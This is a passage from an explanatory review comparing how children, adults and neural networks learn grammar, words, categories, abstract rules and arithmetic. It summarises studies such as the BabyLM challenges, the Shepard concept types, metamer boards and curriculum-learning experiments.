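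The human results are also limited, because the experiment taught adults a few rules, and these may have been too easy for a difference in difficulty to appear. Adults can count words deliberately, which a two-year-old can't, so the experiment doesn't show whether a child could learn such rules as part of a first language.

The human evidence is stronger for mild preferences than for absolute limits. Experiments by Jennifer Culbertson and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite, found that both children and adults learn harmonic noun-phrase orders more easily than mixed ones. Xu and colleagues' models showed a comparable preference in how fast they learned. Together, these results are some of the best evidence that people and models share a bias, though they come from separate experiments with very different materials. None of these studies gave people and models the same rules and the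 same number of examples, and without such an experiment it isn't possible to say how similar the two are in what they find hard to learn.

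## Learning words and facts from small amounts of data

To compare how people and models learn language from similar amounts of data, some researchers train a small model on about as many words as a child hears, and others give adults and a large pretrained model the same few new facts to learn. People and models still differ in both cases, though the tests themselves cause some of the differences.

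### Grammar from a child's ration of text

Most tests of small models' grammar use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. BLiMP, the most widely used collection, has 67,000 pairs covering 12 grammatical phenomena.

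*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compiles the scores of models trained on at most 100 million words. The best, GPT-BERT, reached 86 percent on the BLiMP grammar test after training on 100 million words. GPT-2 reached 66 percent with 10 million words and 75 percent with 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90 percent. Bazin and colleagues consider the adult score a fair target because children process grammar much like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

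GPT-BERT, the better learner, is less like a child because it is partly a masked model, which reads text in both directions. The top two systems in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) also read text in both directions.

The BabyLM competition received 32 models in 2025. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry trained on 100 million words matched GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. The best entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT. Among models trained on 10 million words, the best entry beat GPT-BERT by one point. Many teams ordered the text from simple to complex to imitate childhood, but changes to the network or its training objective helped more.

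These averages combine very different results for different phenomena. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 competition had learned a diverse range of constructions, which are pairings of a form with a meaning. Models learn other skills late or not at all. In the 2025 competition, models didn't get better at forming the past tense of invented verbs over the first 10 to 50 million words of training. One study from the same workshop tested whether models can detect when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation. Even after training on 100 million words, the models did worse than children, especially at judging whether a speaker had given the right amount of information.

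*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from four phenomena that children master even though they rarely or never hear the sentences that would settle the rule. One is forming yes/no questions. To turn "the man who did read the book will leave" into a question, a speaker has to move "will", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, rather than "did", which comes first. Sentences that distinguish this rule from "move the first auxiliary" made up only 0.22 percent of the training text, yet children come to follow the right rule between the ages of three and six.

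GPT-2 scored 65 percent on the whole test after training on 10 million words and 69 percent after 50 million. Bazin and colleagues summarize its results on yes/no questions as hardly above chance at any size. An earlier experiment tested the bias more directly. It trained a transformer on 9.6 million words of conversations with children, then on questions that fit both a structural rule and a rival rule. When the two rules gave different answers, the transformer followed the structural one only 26 percent of the time. Children and small models therefore seem to differ in inductive bias here, and the extra text in these studies did little to correct it.

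Yang, Bisazza and colleagues stress that models do better than chance with so little text, which they take as a challenge to the claim that such learning requires inborn grammar. But Bazin and colleagues stress that the models fall well short of people, and conclude that their success can't refute that claim. Both groups are right about the scores. The text evidently contains some usable evidence, and these networks use it poorly. It is harder to say how far they are behind children, because the experiments with children used other tasks.

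GPT-2 scored 61 percent on BLiMP whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. On the four harder phenomena, however, training on 10 million words of a mixture made mostly of transcribed speech gave a score of 65 percent, compared with 49 percent for the same amount of Wikipedia.

### Which words come first

Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen introduced the standard way of comparing the order in which models and children learn words in *Word acquisition in neural language models* (2022). They measured a word's surprisal at many points in a model's training and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. They took the point where surprisal had fallen about halfway as the word's age of acquisition. They compared these ages with the ages when children start to say the same words, according to their parents.

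Word frequency predicted the order in which models learned words far better than the order in which children did. Concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can see or touch, had clearly different effects on children and models. Both were slower to learn words that appeared in longer sentences.

A later regression in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) shows how these factors combine in children. The figures give the share of the variation in children's ages of acquisition that each factor explains:

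| Factor | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Frequency alone | 0.4% |
| Sentence length alone | 3% |
| Word class alone (noun, verb, function word and so on) | 20% |
| Concreteness alone | 26% |
| All of these and word length | 42% |
| The same without frequency | 36% |

Among words of similar class and concreteness, children learn the more frequent ones earlier. Across all words, frequency alone looks useless for predicting when children will learn a word, because the most frequent words are function words such as "the" and "of", which children say late. Frequency matters to both children and networks, but a child also has a strong reason to learn "ball" before "of". A network trained only on text has no visual experience of balls, and "of" gives it far more chances to improve its predictions.

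In 2025, BabyLM began scoring models on how well their word learning matches the ages at which children learn words, and one entry did particularly well. But a correlation doesn't show that the order in which a model learns words reflects more than simple properties of those words. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested this by adding models' learning order to a regression that already included frequency, concreteness and word class, but this did not improve the predictions. The study also trained models on the language that individual children had heard and used them to predict which words each of 20 children could say. Word frequency alone predicted this slightly better than the models did.

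Children and models also learn words within a single class in different orders. Charpentier and colleagues describe a workshop study in which children produced "a" before "the", while BabyLM models learned "the" first. Part of any such difference may come from how learning is measured. A child has to say the word, and may understand "the" long before doing so, while a model only has to predict it.

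### From single names to an expectation about names

Frank suggests that children's word learning speeds up partly through "learning to learn", using what they already know about their language to interpret new words. A well-known example is the shape bias, the expectation that objects with the same name share a shape. In an experiment published in 2002, Linda Smith and colleagues spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds names for categories whose members shared a shape. The children then expected the names of entirely new objects to apply to other objects of the same shape. Psychologists call such a generalisation about generalisations an overhypothesis.

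In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) looked for the same step in small transformers. The training text consisted of sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which the three invented adjectives stand for a shape, a colour and a texture. For each of the 32 nouns, the shape word stays the same while the colour and texture words vary. The models always preferred the right shape word to a wrong one for the nouns they were trained on. With nouns they had never seen, they chose the "correct" shape word 50 to 52 percent of the time, which is chance.

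Cacioli concludes that the models memorised examples without forming the overhypothesis. But this test gave the models no example of the new noun, so even a perfect learner would have had to guess. The Bayesian model that Cacioli used as an ideal learner makes this clear. It has a number α that is small when each category tends to have a single shape. If a proportion β of all categories have a given shape, and the learner has seen one member of a new category with that shape, the probability that the next member shares it is

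$$P(\text{same shape} \mid \text{one example}) = \frac{1 + \alpha\beta}{1 + \alpha}$$

Cacioli's ideal learner inferred an α of 0.005 from the training text. With ten equally common shapes, β is 0.1, and the probability that a noun's second example has the same shape as its first is 99.6 percent. The learner inferred an α of 0.78 from a scrambled text, where the stable feature differed from noun to noun, and this lowers the probability to 61 percent. Before the first example, the probability of any given shape is 10 percent in both cases, so the overhypothesis helps only after the learner has seen an example.

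A follow-up test did provide an example, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing". After the models read it, the right shape word for a zull rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28. But the word rose almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The example had made "sallo" more likely in general and taught the models almost nothing about zulls.

This is better evidence that the models lacked the overhypothesis, but Cacioli found a weakness in it. The models' internal activity was almost identical for all new nouns, because training had never adjusted the weights that encode them. A model that can't tell "zull" from other new nouns can't apply an example only to zulls, whatever it has learned about shapes. Children, by contrast, can hear the difference between two new words. A fairer test would first train the models on sentences that mention the new nouns without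 describing them.

### Eight sentences about chess

In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, a 2025 cognitive science conference paper, Han and McClelland gave 72 adults and three language models the same task, which was to learn eight sentences about an invented ranking of famous Americans by chess skill. The ranking might run Lincoln, Einstein, Roosevelt, Presley, Kennedy. Each sentence compared two neighbours in the ranking, and the learner had to answer true or false. For the first pair, one sentence would say that Lincoln is better than Einstein (true) and the other that Lincoln is worse than Einstein (false). The two names in a pair always came in the same order.

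People went through the set 20 times and saw the right answer after each response. They needed ten rounds on average to pass 90 percent. The models, which had 67 to 70 billion weights, needed 35 rounds of fine-tuning, including a long early stretch with little progress. The speed of fine-tuning depends on settings such as the size of each weight change, so we can conclude little from this gap alone. The models also ended up with better recall. Every fine-tuning run reached 100 percent, while 18 of the 72 people never learned the items well enough to be included in Han and McClelland's later analysis.

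The test then covered all ten pairs of names in both orders. Some questions reversed a learned sentence, for example by asking whether Einstein is worse than Lincoln. Others required a chain of inferences, such as using two learned facts to work out that Lincoln is better than Roosevelt. The people who had learned the items scored 90 percent when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, and 86 percent when it put Presley first. The fine-tuned models scored 79 and 73 percent. The models performed at chance on reversed sentences, although they remembered the originals perfectly.

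The best human learners had reorganised the material into a single ranking. After the test, 29 of the 54 remaining participants reported keeping the whole ranking firmly in mind while learning, and 37 reported doing so during the test. These "rankers" were about ten points more accurate than the others and answered all kinds of question at about the same speed. The others, who seem to have recalled separate facts and combined them when asked, took longer over reversals and most chains. This difference in speed supports the rankers' reports, although people who did well may be more inclined to say afterwards that they had a strategy.

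Han and McClelland also tested in-context learning by putting five rounds of the items in the prompt. The models now passed 90 percent within two rounds, faster than people, and handled the implied facts better than after fine-tuning. They still did worse than people on these facts, and made more mistakes on chains of inference if Presley ranked above Einstein, even when they could reason in writing first.

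The researchers then replaced the separate sentences with a single line that listed the five names in order. One of the models, Llama 3.1, became nearly perfect and stopped needing longer reasoning for names further apart. It could therefore use the representation that the most successful people had built, but it hadn't built it on its own. The models date from 2024, and newer ones trained to reason at length may well write out the ranking themselves. That would help while the sentences are in the prompt, but it wouldn't change how ordinary fine-tuning stores them.

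In-context learning also depends on a lot of earlier training. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models couldn't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. They cite evidence that the circuits for in-context learning appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times as many words as a child hears by adolescence. Some models learned the chess facts faster than people did, but they first needed training on far more language than people do.

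### Building the bias in

A network might need less text if it started with a better inductive bias. Bayesian models can learn from few examples because researchers give them an explicit prior over possible rules, but they are hard to apply to real text. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to combine the strengths of Bayesian models and neural networks. They drew many small artificial languages from a Bayesian prior and trained a network on each in turn. After each language, they adjusted the network's starting weights so that it would learn the next one faster. With enough languages, the starting weights come to bias the network towards languages that are likely under the prior.

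The resulting network learned simple formal patterns from a few examples, as a Bayesian model does. It could also learn from ordinary English, and it handled recursion (phrases nested inside phrases of the same kind) better than a standard network. McCoy and Griffiths conclude that their approach allows learning from limited natural text.

A reply, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that the simulations do not support this conclusion. It grants that the result would be important if correct, because it would suggest that language models with something like Universal Grammar could model how children learn. It adds that earlier attempts to show that models can learn from a human amount of language gave the models much more data than children get, and easier tasks.

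The dispute is about how much less English text a model needs when it has the prior. Neither success on small formal patterns nor a somewhat better score after the same amount of English settles this. GPT-2's BLiMP score rose by nine points when its training text grew tenfold. On that trend, one extra point is worth about 30 percent more text, which is tiny compared with the gap between children and large models. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues found another reason for caution when they built three biases into their models, two specific to language and one general. All three improved grammar overall, but none consistently helped with the four phenomena that children learn from so little evidence.

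### Sentences that mislead trained readers

People and models still misread some sentences in a language they have finished learning, because the task is hard. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on seven hard sentence structures. Four were garden-path structures, which lead the reader to a wrong interpretation that they later have to give up. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, when it reasoned a little or a lot before answering.

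| Sentence and question | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garden path:* While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? (No) | 13.3 | 32 | 87 |
| *Garden path:* The complex houses married soldiers. Are there complex houses? (No) | 18.5 | 45 | 81 |
| *Garden path:* The policeman saw the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? (No) | 29.7 | 45 | 92 |
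| *Garden path:* The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? (No) | 41.7 | 65 | 94 |
| *Several negations:* No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. Can you ignore head injuries? (Yes) | 28.0 | 83 | 82 |
| *Nested clauses:* The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. Who did the student like? (The teacher) | 32.3 | 98 | 98 |
| *Similar nouns:* The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. Did the barber climb the mountain? (No) | 36.9 | 100 | 99 |

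People did badly on all the sentences, scoring 26 percent on garden paths and 32 percent on the rest. GPT-5, at low reasoning effort, scored 47 percent on garden paths and 94 percent on the rest. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that nested clauses and similar nouns strain people's working memory, which is less of a problem for a model that has the whole sentence in its input, while garden paths require a reader to discard an interpretation. They say this explanation still needs testing.

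People were also under time pressure. They saw each word for less than half a second and had five seconds to answer, with a missing answer counted as wrong, while the models had the whole sentence available. The human scores partly reflect this pressure, so the structures' order of difficulty is more informative than the gap in accuracy. That order was fairly similar for people and models. Larger models tended to match the human order more closely, and the best match, from OpenAI's o4-mini, had a rank correlation of 0.93, though with only seven structures this is a rough measure.

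One of the four types of garden-path sentence may not measure misreading. When the hunting sentence was rewritten as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", people still answered correctly only 19 percent of the time, and GPT-5 at low effort did no better on the rewritten sentences than on the originals. Most people probably inferred, reasonably, that a man who hunts near a running deer is hunting that deer. For the other three types, people and GPT-5 both did better on the rewritten versions, as one would expect if the original wording misled them.

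More reasoning raised GPT-5's average score on garden-path sentences from 47 to about 88 percent, close to its 93 percent on the other structures. Its weights were the same in both conditions, so it had already learned most of the grammar it needed to answer these questions. Smaller models often did worse on garden-path sentences when they reasoned first.

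## New categories and abstract rules taught to people and networks

In a category-learning experiment, a learner sees unfamiliar objects one at a time, sorts each into one of two groups and then finds out whether the answer was right. Networks can be given exactly the same examples as people, so these experiments offer the most closely matched data of any available comparison. The match still isn't perfect, because adults have already spent a lifetime sorting things.

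### Six ways to sort eight objects

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins designed the best-known set of these tasks in 1961. *Cobweb* (2024) describes their eight objects as large or small, black or white, and triangular or square. There are 70 ways to put four of the objects into category A and the rest into category B. These reduce to six types if it doesn't matter which feature is used for which part of the rule. The table gives an example of each type.

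| Type | Objects in category A | Length of shortest formula | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | All black objects | 1 | 1 |
| II | Black triangles and white squares | 4 | 2 |
| III | Black triangles and large squares | 4 | 1.5 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of: large, black, triangular | 5 | 1.5 |
| V | Black objects except the small square, plus the small white square | 6 | 2 |
| VI | Objects with exactly one or all three of: large, black, triangular | 10 | 3 |

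The length is the number of times features are mentioned in the shortest formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not". For example, Type II is "(black and triangle) or (white and square)", which has four mentions. This length is one version of what psychologists call Boolean complexity. In 2000, Jacob Feldman showed that the longer a concept's shortest formula is, the harder people find the concept to learn.

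*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) gives the order of difficulty for people as Type I, then II, then III, IV and V about equal, then VI. Formula length nearly matches this order, but Types II and III both have length 4. Allowing "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both) in the formulas would cut Type II to length 2. But it would also cut Type VI to length 3, making it shorter than Type III, although people find Type VI by far the hardest. How simple a rule is therefore depends on which logical operations come easily to the learner.

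The human order also changes with the materials. According to *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (2014), Type II loses its early place when the features are hard to see separately, as the brightness and saturation of a colour are. Four rhesus monkeys that learned Types I to IV found Type II the hardest. This fits another measure of complexity, sensitivity, which counts how many changes to a single feature would move an object x into the other category:

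$$s(f,x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus j})\right]$$

Here f is the rule, n is the number of features, and x^{⊕j} is x with feature j switched. Average sensitivity over the eight objects is higher for Type II than for Types III and IV. Type II is easy for a learner that notices that size is irrelevant, and hard for one that relies on overall similarity. It is therefore more useful for finding out how a learner works than Types I and VI, which come first and last on either measure.

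Language models also do worse on longer rules. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, taught models an invented word, "bnik", through examples alone. A prompt might state that Alice has bnik of the apples when she has 10 out of 15, but not when she has 3 out of 10. After ten positive and ten negative examples, the model had to judge a new case. The word's hidden meaning contained one to five operators ("fewer than 5" contains one). From the simplest to the most complex meanings, average accuracy fell from 90 to 74 percent for Qwen2-72B, the largest of the four models, and from 83 to 66 percent for Gemma 2 9B. The correlations between complexity and accuracy were strong, from −0.85 to −0.96, but each rests on only five averages. Complexity affects models in the same direction as people, but no people took this test,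 so it doesn't show that both find the same rules hard.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tested GPT-4 on examples that fitted both a one-feature rule (Type I) and a majority vote among three features (Type IV). GPT-4 followed the one-feature rule, but switched to the majority rule when only that rule fitted the examples. Given the link between priors and sample size, a learner with this preference should need fewer examples to learn simple rules.

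*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) proposes a stricter comparison, using a rule-learning task for which data on human learning curves and errors already exist. The paper argues that if a model reproduced both, this would be behavioural evidence that the model uses logical operators similar to people's. A general preference for simple rules is much weaker evidence, because very different learners have it.

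### Simple rules first

One of those learners is a tiny network trained only on the task itself. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, asked 87 adults to sort eight pictures of bees, which differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, into good and bad. In every problem, a rule based on one feature did better than chance but got some bees wrong. The participants went through the full set 48 times, with feedback. The researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer of 20 units on the same problems, starting from small random weights.

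People and networks both learned the bees that fitted the one-feature rules sooner than the exceptions. Rubruck and colleagues inferred from each person's answers which rule they were using at each stage, and calculated that rule's sensitivity. Sensitivity rose during learning in both people and networks.

The early rules still influenced people after they had learned the full rule. In one kind of problem, any of the three features could serve as a rough first rule. Twenty people mastered such a problem and then judged bees with one feature hidden. The more they had relied on a feature while learning, the more they relied on it in this test.

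This shared simplicity bias can arise without a lifetime of experience or an inner logical language, since the small networks had neither. It is only weak evidence that people and networks represent the bees in the same way, because the bias may have different causes. A network trained by small weight changes may learn single features first because they give the clearest early signal, while a person may deliberately try the rule "short wings are good" before more complicated rules.

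Different networks also find the same examples easy. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of an image-recognition network, each from a different random start, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For most photographs, at any stage of training, either nearly all copies were right or nearly all were wrong. If the copies had learned independently, about half of them would have been right on each photograph when accuracy was 50 percent. Stronger architectures learned the examples that weaker ones had learned before learning others.

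The networks no longer learned examples in a common order when Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels or used certain artificial images. On a real dataset, AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned the examples in a substantially different order from the networks. The order therefore depends on both the natural data and the type of learner. This limits how much agreement among networks can support the natural abstraction hypothesis, because other kinds of learner, including people, may learn in a different order.

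### Features, labels and visual experience

The experiment by Qiu and Leong described in the first section, in which size was hardest for children and shape for the network, also varied the number of labels and the difficulty of the examples. In the aligned version, the two objects in a contrasting pair differed only in the feature that mattered. In the distracting version, other features differed too. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

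| Feature and version | Children, 1 label in 6 | Children, all 6 labels | Network, 1 label in 6 | Network, all 6 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, aligned | 69 | 100 | 91 | 90 |
| Size, distracting | 56 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| Shape, aligned | 100 | 96 | 53 | 80 |
| Shape, distracting | 79 | 90 | 60 | 60 |

Children had no trouble with size when given aligned pairs and all six labels, so their difficulty with size depended on the examples. The network, however, found shape hardest in both versions. Extra labels made no reliable difference to children overall but clearly helped the network with aligned shapes. Each percentage for children comes from only about eight children, so small differences mean little.

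Qiu and Leong suggest pretraining as a factor for future work to examine. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, studied networks already trained on visual data. They asked 91 adults to give each of 120 photographed items to one of two dinosaurs with different tastes. Participants weren't told the rule, which might be that one dinosaur liked metallic things. No participant saw the same photograph twice, so they had to generalise every time.

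For each of 86 pretrained networks, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the network's representations of the photographs a participant had seen so far, then tested how well it predicted that participant's next choice. Most networks predicted choices better than chance, and the seven best were all versions of CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions. Sixteen networks predicted choices better than the features the researchers had used to build the task. This suggests that these networks represent properties such as "metallic" in a similar way to people.

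Across this task and a similar one with rewards, networks trained on more images predicted people better, with a correlation of 0.52. Among models of the same size trained on the same dataset, those that learned from captions did better than those that learned only by comparing images, although captions supply extra information. Demircan and colleagues tested the representations that networks bring to such a task, not how the networks themselves learn a new category, because the simple classifier did all the learning.

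### Boards with a rule and boards that only resemble them

A learner can do well on examples made by an abstract rule by picking up statistical regularities that the rule produces, without learning the rule itself. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, devised a way to tell whether a learner has learned the rule or only the regularities.

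The task is a game on a seven-by-seven grid of tiles. One red tile is visible at the start, and clicking any other tile reveals whether it is red or blue. The player must find all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. The red tiles on each board follow one of eight abstract rules: they form a rectangle, a cross, a pyramid, a zigzag, a tree, a symmetrical pattern, a connected loop, or a shape and its copy.

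For each rule, Kumar and colleagues also made "metamers". The word comes from the study of vision, where it means two lights that contain different wavelengths but look the same. A metamer board has much the same statistics as the boards made by a rule, but no rule produced it. The researchers made them in three steps:

1. They hid one tile at a time on boards made by the rule and trained a small network to predict its colour from the other 48. It typically reached at least 95 percent accuracy.
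2. They started a new board with random colours, hid one tile, asked the network for the probability that the tile was red, and coloured it at random with that probability. If xᵢ is the colour of tile i and x₋ᵢ the colours of all the others, this means drawing

$$x_i \sim p(x_i \mid x_{-i})$$

3. They repeated this for all 49 tiles, and went through the whole board 20 times. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

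The resulting boards matched the originals in the balance of red and blue and in how often neighbouring pairs and triples of tiles had the same colour, except that some pair and triple statistics differed for pyramids and symmetrical boards. A metamer of a pyramid board has pyramid-like patches, but its red tiles need not form a pyramid.

Eight hundred people played, 50 for each kind of board. Kumar and colleagues trained separate networks for each kind, on two million games each, and tested them on the same new boards as the people. To score players, they compared the number of blue tiles each player uncovered with the number uncovered by clicking at random next to known red tiles.

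People did much better on boards made by a rule than on metamers (t = 13.8), while the networks did better on metamers than on rule boards (t = 4.9). Psychologists call this crossed pattern a double dissociation. It is more informative than a difference in average skill, because a learner that was simply weaker would do worse on both kinds of board. People clearly did better than the networks on the rule boards. The networks did better than people on seven of the eight kinds of metamer, but their overall advantage was not significant (p = 0.34).

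Some rules did not fit the pattern. People did about equally well on symmetrical boards and their metamers, perhaps because symmetry is hard to notice when tiles appear one by one. The networks did better on rectangles and crosses than on their metamers, so they may have learned something close to those two rules. Overall, three other architectures, including a transformer, also did better on metamers than on boards that followed the rules, even after eight million games each.

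The strongest evidence about representation comes from networks trained only on boards made by a rule. For some rules, these networks did at least as well on the metamers, which they had never seen, as on new boards made by that rule. This makes sense if a network had encoded the local patterns that pyramids and their metamers share, since a network that had encoded "pyramid" should do worse when there is no pyramid. In one half-finished game with a shape and its copy, all ten people who saw the position clicked near where the copy had to be, but the network didn't click anywhere near it.

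There are other possible explanations. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the metamers may contain regularities that suit networks, because a network made them. They also checked only neighbouring pairs and triples of tiles, so the metamers may have fewer patterns that link distant tiles. The networks may therefore struggle partly with distance rather than abstraction. The experiments on impossible languages have the same ambiguity.

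The people and the networks also had very different experience. The networks played millions of games, while the people had no training but already knew what a rectangle and a pyramid were. Kumar and colleagues allow that a simple architecture trained on large-scale data might learn such abstractions. They studied the networks' behaviour but not their internal activity, so the conclusion about representation is an inference from behaviour.

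### When the order of examples matters

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) used a task that people could solve by a rule or by memory. Each of the 530 participants saw a picture surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, and had to press the right digit. During training, the answer was always three places clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. But each picture also had a fixed digit, so participants could memorise the pairs instead.

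The researchers varied how often pictures recurred by making the frequency of the r-th most common picture proportional to 1/r^α. At α = 0 all pictures were equally common, and at α = 4 a single picture made up about 92 percent of trials. People who trained at α = 0 applied the rule correctly to new pictures 86 percent of the time but were at chance at recalling the digit of a familiar one. Those who trained at α = 4 scored 17 percent on new pictures and 97 percent on recall. Like people, small transformers switched from the rule to memory as α rose, and they did so at about the same value. With an even mixture of varied and repetitive trials, 34 percent of people and 62 percent of transformers learned both strategies.

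People and transformers seemed to apply the rule in similar steps. One part of the transformer linked each digit to the picture three places before it, and another found the picture that matched the central one and copied its linked digit. In a version of the task that showed only the part of the ring around the mouse pointer, people who had learned the rule typically found the matching picture and then moved three places on. But the transformer linked all the pairs at once, while people linked only the pair they needed.

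But training order affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied trials first applied the rule better than people who saw the repetitive trials first, and their recall was no worse. In either order, the transformers learned whichever strategy the first half favoured, then lost it while learning the other. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic interference, and it happens when new weight changes overwrite what earlier ones had stored. The evidence that people benefited from seeing the varied trials first was stronger for the rule alone (p = 0.019) than for a combined measure of both strategies (p = 0.036, with a Bayes factor just under 1, which favours neither a benefit nor its absence).

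Another experiment found that training order can help both people and networks learn. *Curriculum learning in humans and neural networks* (Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2025) had 200 people judge clouds of moving coloured dots. One key was correct for yellow dots moving up and blue dots moving down, and the other key for the remaining two combinations, so the task was a noisy version of Type II. The networks had only four hidden units and learned a mathematical task with the same structure. The table shows the percentage of learners that scored above 65 percent on a final test of hard trials.

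| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| From easy to hard | 60 | 11.5 |
| Same trials in random order | 40 | 1.1 |
| Hard trials throughout | 30 | 0 |
| Mostly one half of the combinations first, then mostly the other | 16 | 0 |

Starting with easy trials helped both people and networks. Teaching one half of the task before the other impaired both, even though many learners did well by the end of training. This suggests that people, too, forgot the first half as they learned the second.

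Strittmatter and colleagues' easy-to-hard order kept all four combinations in use and changed only how noisy they were, so later training did not replace earlier learning, whereas the second half of Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's training favoured a different strategy from the first. The size of the network probably matters too, because in earlier work that Strittmatter and colleagues cite, easy-to-hard training did not significantly improve a deep network. The evidence therefore doesn't show that, in general, people benefit from a curriculum and networks don't.

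### Networks with a history of learning

Most of the networks described so far began with random weights. Others first go through meta-learning, in which they are trained on many tasks so that they learn new ones faster. McCoy and Griffiths' language network was trained this way, and so were Kumar and colleagues' networks, though their training used only one kind of board.

*Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) compared ordinary and meta-trained networks on tasks that contain several patterns of different strength. In one of them, the network had to learn a matrix W that turns one list of numbers into another. Any such matrix is a sum of separate patterns,

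$$W=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

where sᵢ is the strength of pattern i, and uᵢ and vᵢ describe its form. An ordinary network learns a pattern in a time roughly proportional to 1/sᵢ, so a pattern twice as strong takes about half as long. Networks that had practised on many such problems picked up almost all the patterns at the same time. The paper concludes that "simple things first" isn't a general law of neural networks, because the order of learning also depends on what the learner already expects.

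Training on realistic problems can also make a network's pattern of difficulty more like people's. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, had the language model Claude 2 write about 10,000 realistic category problems, such as telling healthy from unhealthy food by its sodium, fat and protein content. They meta-trained a network on these problems and tested it on the six Shepard types. The types had the same order of difficulty for the network as for people. The mean squared difference between the network's error rates and people's was 0.03, compared with 0.26 for a network meta-trained on problems from a hand-made statistical formula.

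This is some of the best evidence that a mismatch in difficulty can come from earlier experience rather than architecture. But the researchers adjusted how random each network's answers were to fit the human data, which helps match the size of the errors. A language model trained on human writing may also pass on people's biases along with facts about the world. And a similar order of difficulty doesn't imply a similar learning speed. In an earlier version of the work, *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024), the network stopped improving after four blocks of trials, while people kept learning most of the types until the end. In that version, a language model used directly explained human category learning less well than the meta-trained network did.

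Networks that practise on logical rules match people less closely on Type II. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, the networks practised on rules drawn from a prior that favours short formulas. They followed the general human trend, but at some settings Type II was harder for them to learn than Type III.

Meta-training alone isn't enough to make networks as sensitive to abstract rules as people are, since Kumar and colleagues' networks fell short even after training on millions of boards. Their training material was far narrower than that of Jagadish and colleagues' network, though, and included no shapes from outside the game. Testing a broadly pretrained network on the same boards and metamers would help to show whether the gap came from the architecture of Kumar and colleagues' networks or from their limited training.

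## Adding and multiplying whole numbers

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that one had been among the most important unsolved problems in group theory, and that he hadn't necessarily expected to see another solved in his lifetime. Six months earlier, researchers at Google had reported that leading models could not reliably add two long numbers without a calculator. People, by contrast, always learn to add before they learn to prove theorems about groups.

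Arithmetic is a good subject for comparing what people and models find hard. Researchers know the right answer to every problem and the procedure that produces it. They can make as many new problems as they like, and they can often tell from a wrong answer which step failed.

### Errors in long addition

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models with prompts of the form "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Each model was given 10,000 sums, made up of 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best of 2025. The lenient marking ignored commas and accepted a response if any number in it was correct. Even so, every model that worked without code fell well below 100 percent accuracy as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at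 20 digits.

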